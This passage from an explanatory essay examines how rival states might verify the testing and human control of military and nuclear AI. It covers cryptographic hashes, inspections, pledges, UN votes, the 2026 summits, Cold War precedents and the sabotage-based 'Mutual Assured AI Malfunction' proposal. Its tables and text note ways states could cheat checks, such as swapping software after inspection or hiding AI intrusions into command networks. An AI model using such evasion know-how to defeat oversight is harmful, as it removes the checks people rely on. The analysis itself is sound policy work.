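| Hotline for accidents with autonomous systems | What the other side says, and how soon | Call an attack an accident, or leave the phone unanswered |
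| Inspection of test procedures | Test sites, records and perhaps a sample trial | Change the software after the inspectors leave |
| Limits on AI in particular nuclear functions | Physical connections between computers, or a drone where none should be | Add a connection later, or hide an intrusion |

Cryptography could make it harder to swap the software after a test. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing the file at all almost certainly changes the string. A could give B the string for its tested software. An inspector could later have the warning centre's computer recalculate the string, without seeing the code. But A's computer could use the tested copy for the inspector's check while running different software, so both sides would first need a machine they trusted to do the calculation. They would also need a new string every time A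 retrained the model.

Shared standards offer less proof that a state's software is reliable, but they also reveal less about how it works. Two states could agree that any missile-warning model must be tested on moonrises, research rockets and failing sensors, and then each could run the tests in private. Neither would learn anything certain about the other's software. But if one state wanted reliable software and had overlooked one of those cases, the list might prevent a false alarm.

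Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI look different from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Inspectors could then look for a type of machine instead of reading code. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce the standards, and companies would join to keep access to government contracts. The scheme seems better suited to products that companies sell to armies than to a secret warning centre, where a government could run a second copy on ordinary chips.

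A limit on what a machine does is often easier to check than a limit on how its software works. If two navies agreed to keep underwater drones away from missile submarines, a submarine's crew might detect a violation themselves. A ban on sending AI agents into nuclear command networks would be harder to check, because the targeted state may never notice the intrusion.

### What have nuclear-armed states promised?

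Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known pledge when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for developing military AI prudently, but did not mention testing. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the same administration, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement, but he counted it as a success that both governments' accounts of the meeting included the same sentence.

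The United States, Britain and France had promised more in August 2022, when they committed to human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover missile warning and intelligence, where most nuclear uses of AI are likely to be, whereas the sentence agreed in Lima covers only the final decision. Even the broader promise allows software to carry out most of an action if a person takes part.

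The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) lists pledges or similar statements on human control of nuclear weapons from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. In February 2026 India said that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces. But Russia has also opposed putting terms such as "reliability" and "predictability", two qualities that tests are supposed to measure, into international agreements on military AI, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

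### Why did they vote against a similar text?

On 1 December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which Mexico had proposed. Member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. They urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies requiring this and, where national security allowed, to explain how they carried them out. The resolution is not binding and does not call for testing.

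The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

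Britain, France and the United States objected in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the text included too little about the benefits of AI, and they repeated their own promise of human control. The United Nations' transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not address what human control specifically requires in the nuclear field. Egypt also supported it, but regretted how much Mexico had removed to try to win over nuclear-armed states that "still elected to turn their back".

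The American position on military AI in general had changed more sharply. In 2024 only Russia and North Korea opposed a resolution on it in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States supported that resolution, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The American delegation objected that the 2025 resolution might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in Klare (2025), *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

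### The 2026 summits

The main international meeting on military AI is the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit, last held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document had 20 principles. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that they included robust testing, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". That exception lets each government decide what to share with its rivals.

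Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed the declaration there. A later list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spanish foreign ministry, 2026) has 45 names, including Britain, France and Pakistan. Neither the United States nor China is on it, although the United States had endorsed both earlier summit documents and China had endorsed the first. More than 60 countries had endorsed the 2024 document (RSIS, 2026). Delegates said that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate to sign (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026).

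Washington and Beijing have made more progress with each other. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced regular talks on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are nearly the same, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House gave no start date for the channel, and the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) says it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

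In November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, and agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. The agreement extends beyond nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The newest proposal is British. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

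- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Independent checks would come closer to verified testing than any of the pledges above. But the four aims apply to developers, not armies. Nobody has signed anything yet, though Burnham hopes for signatures at a summit in November 2027. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president.

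States without nuclear weapons keep pressing those that have them. In early December 2026, 75 countries at the first review of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of nuclear arsenals, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat (2026).

### What did Cold War rivals manage?

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other but still agreed on some safety rules. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. Five years later, during the Vietnam War, the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. It required captains to keep clear of the ships they were following, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships. The navies also agreed to meet every year to discuss complaints.

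The agreement did not limit what ships either side could build, and a captain could see for himself whether the other ship was obeying it. Naval officers on both sides thought it reduced dangerous encounters, though it did not end them. The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, and in 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the American aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

Navies could write similar rules for drones. Suppose A and B agreed that any autonomous vessel must stop when it receives a certain signal. B's ships could send the signal and see whether A's drones stopped, which would be a small test of A's software that A could not fake. A would have to accept that B could also stop A's drones whenever it suited B, so the rule might work in peacetime and collapse in a war.

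The United States and the Soviet Union also each had an interest in the other locking its nuclear weapons. Permissive action links are devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them at a public conference, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The idea was simple enough to share without revealing the design of a warhead. The Soviet Union did develop its own locks, although it is hard to say how much the speech contributed.

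Sharing the devices themselves was harder. The United States reportedly turned down a Chinese request for help with such locks in the 1990s. After 2001 it helped Pakistan protect its weapons, but the *New York Times* reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared American devices might contain a hidden off switch. A government would have at least as much reason to suspect AI safety software from a rival, since malicious code is easier to hide than a switch.

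The closest precedent is a temporary centre that the United States and Russia shared at the end of 1999, when both feared that computers might misread the year 2000 and produce false missile warnings. Russian officers came to an air base in Colorado and watched American warning data beside American officers until the danger had passed. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened, at first because of disputes over taxes and liability. The temporary centre was easier to agree on because both sides feared the same fault on the same date, whereas the dates of AI errors will not be known in advance.

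Hotlines have a mixed record. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The new AI channel could fail in the same way. Even if somebody answers, claiming an accident without evidence would do little to convince the other side, as the earlier calculation showed. The two sides could agree beforehand to support such claims by withdrawing similar drones and handing over the software's records.

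### Would a threat of sabotage work better?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after mutual assured destruction, any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this situation already exists. If they are right, a state gains less by racing, and its rivals need not trust it.

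Sabotage can delay a programme without causing a war. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran did not go to war in response. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and in June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites.

The main objection to the proposal is that it adds a new route to war. In nuclear deterrence, retaliation is triggered by a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake once the weapons have exploded. Under the proposal, the trigger is one government's opinion of another's research. Suppose 1 in 100 of state A's large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and state B's spies recognise 90% of such bids but wrongly suspect 5% of the other projects. Out of 1,000 projects, B would correctly suspect 9 and wrongly suspect about 50. If B sabotaged every project it suspected, about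 five in six of its targets would not be bids for dominance, and A would have to decide whether to retaliate.

Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, looks at the same problem from the perspective of a state that fears attack. Such a state can protect its facilities, threaten retaliation, or offer rivals a reason not to attack, such as openness or shared technology. He points out that threats of retaliation work poorly against covert attacks because the victim may not know whom to punish. He also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a state might attack a project that could never have given its rival the ability to launch a disarming first strike.

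Sabotage is also a poor way to get a state to test. A long trial gives B more time to interfere, so A might hurry or hide its work. If A's software failed a test, its engineers might be unable to tell their own mistake from B's tampering, and an ordinary bug could start a crisis. The threat of sabotage would be least useful against warning software, which a state can train and run without the large data centres that make frontier AI projects easy to find.

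### What can a state do alone?

State A can spend more on testing without B's agreement. If a better test range and more staff cut its trials from eighteen months to nine, A would also halve the time during which B might be ahead. The United States is cutting resources for its independent test office, although Trump has asked for an AI test range.

A can publish its standards, as the United States did with its directive on autonomous weapons. B could not be sure that A followed them, but A's own legislators and journalists could hold officials to them. Publishing test results would be more convincing because A would risk B exploiting the weaknesses they revealed. Openness can also make both sides less careful in a close race, so A might do better to publish its methods and keep its scores secret.

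More time to decide would help with any faulty warning, including one caused by a fault that testers missed. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. He also suggests technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", which would stop AI from taking actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. A could install a firebreak without waiting for the talks. Giving up prompt retaliation is harder, especially with a small arsenal. If A expects an attack to destroy 80% of its missiles, waiting would leave it with 80 out of 400, which may be plenty, but only four out of 20.

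A can also keep its sensors independent, with separate software for each. This costs money and may slow the warning slightly, but it gives B no reason to feel less safe.

The usual objection to agreeing to test first is that restraint without verification rewards cheating. If state A tests for eighteen months and state B does not, B gains from A's delay. Supporters of testing reply that reliable forces benefit a state whatever its rival does. This is mostly right for missile warning, because A's own false alarms can start a war however B behaves, and B's haste does not make A's software more accurate. A secure second-strike force strengthens the reply, because A can then be slower than B for a while without losing its ability to retaliate.

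The objection is stronger for AI that finds submarines or breaks into command networks. B might gain a real advantage by deploying it first, and A's careful testing would not protect A. A could make its own submarines and networks harder to attack, which also needs no agreement. But if A wanted B to hold back, A would need a way to check that B was doing so, and these are the programmes both governments would be least willing to show inspectors.
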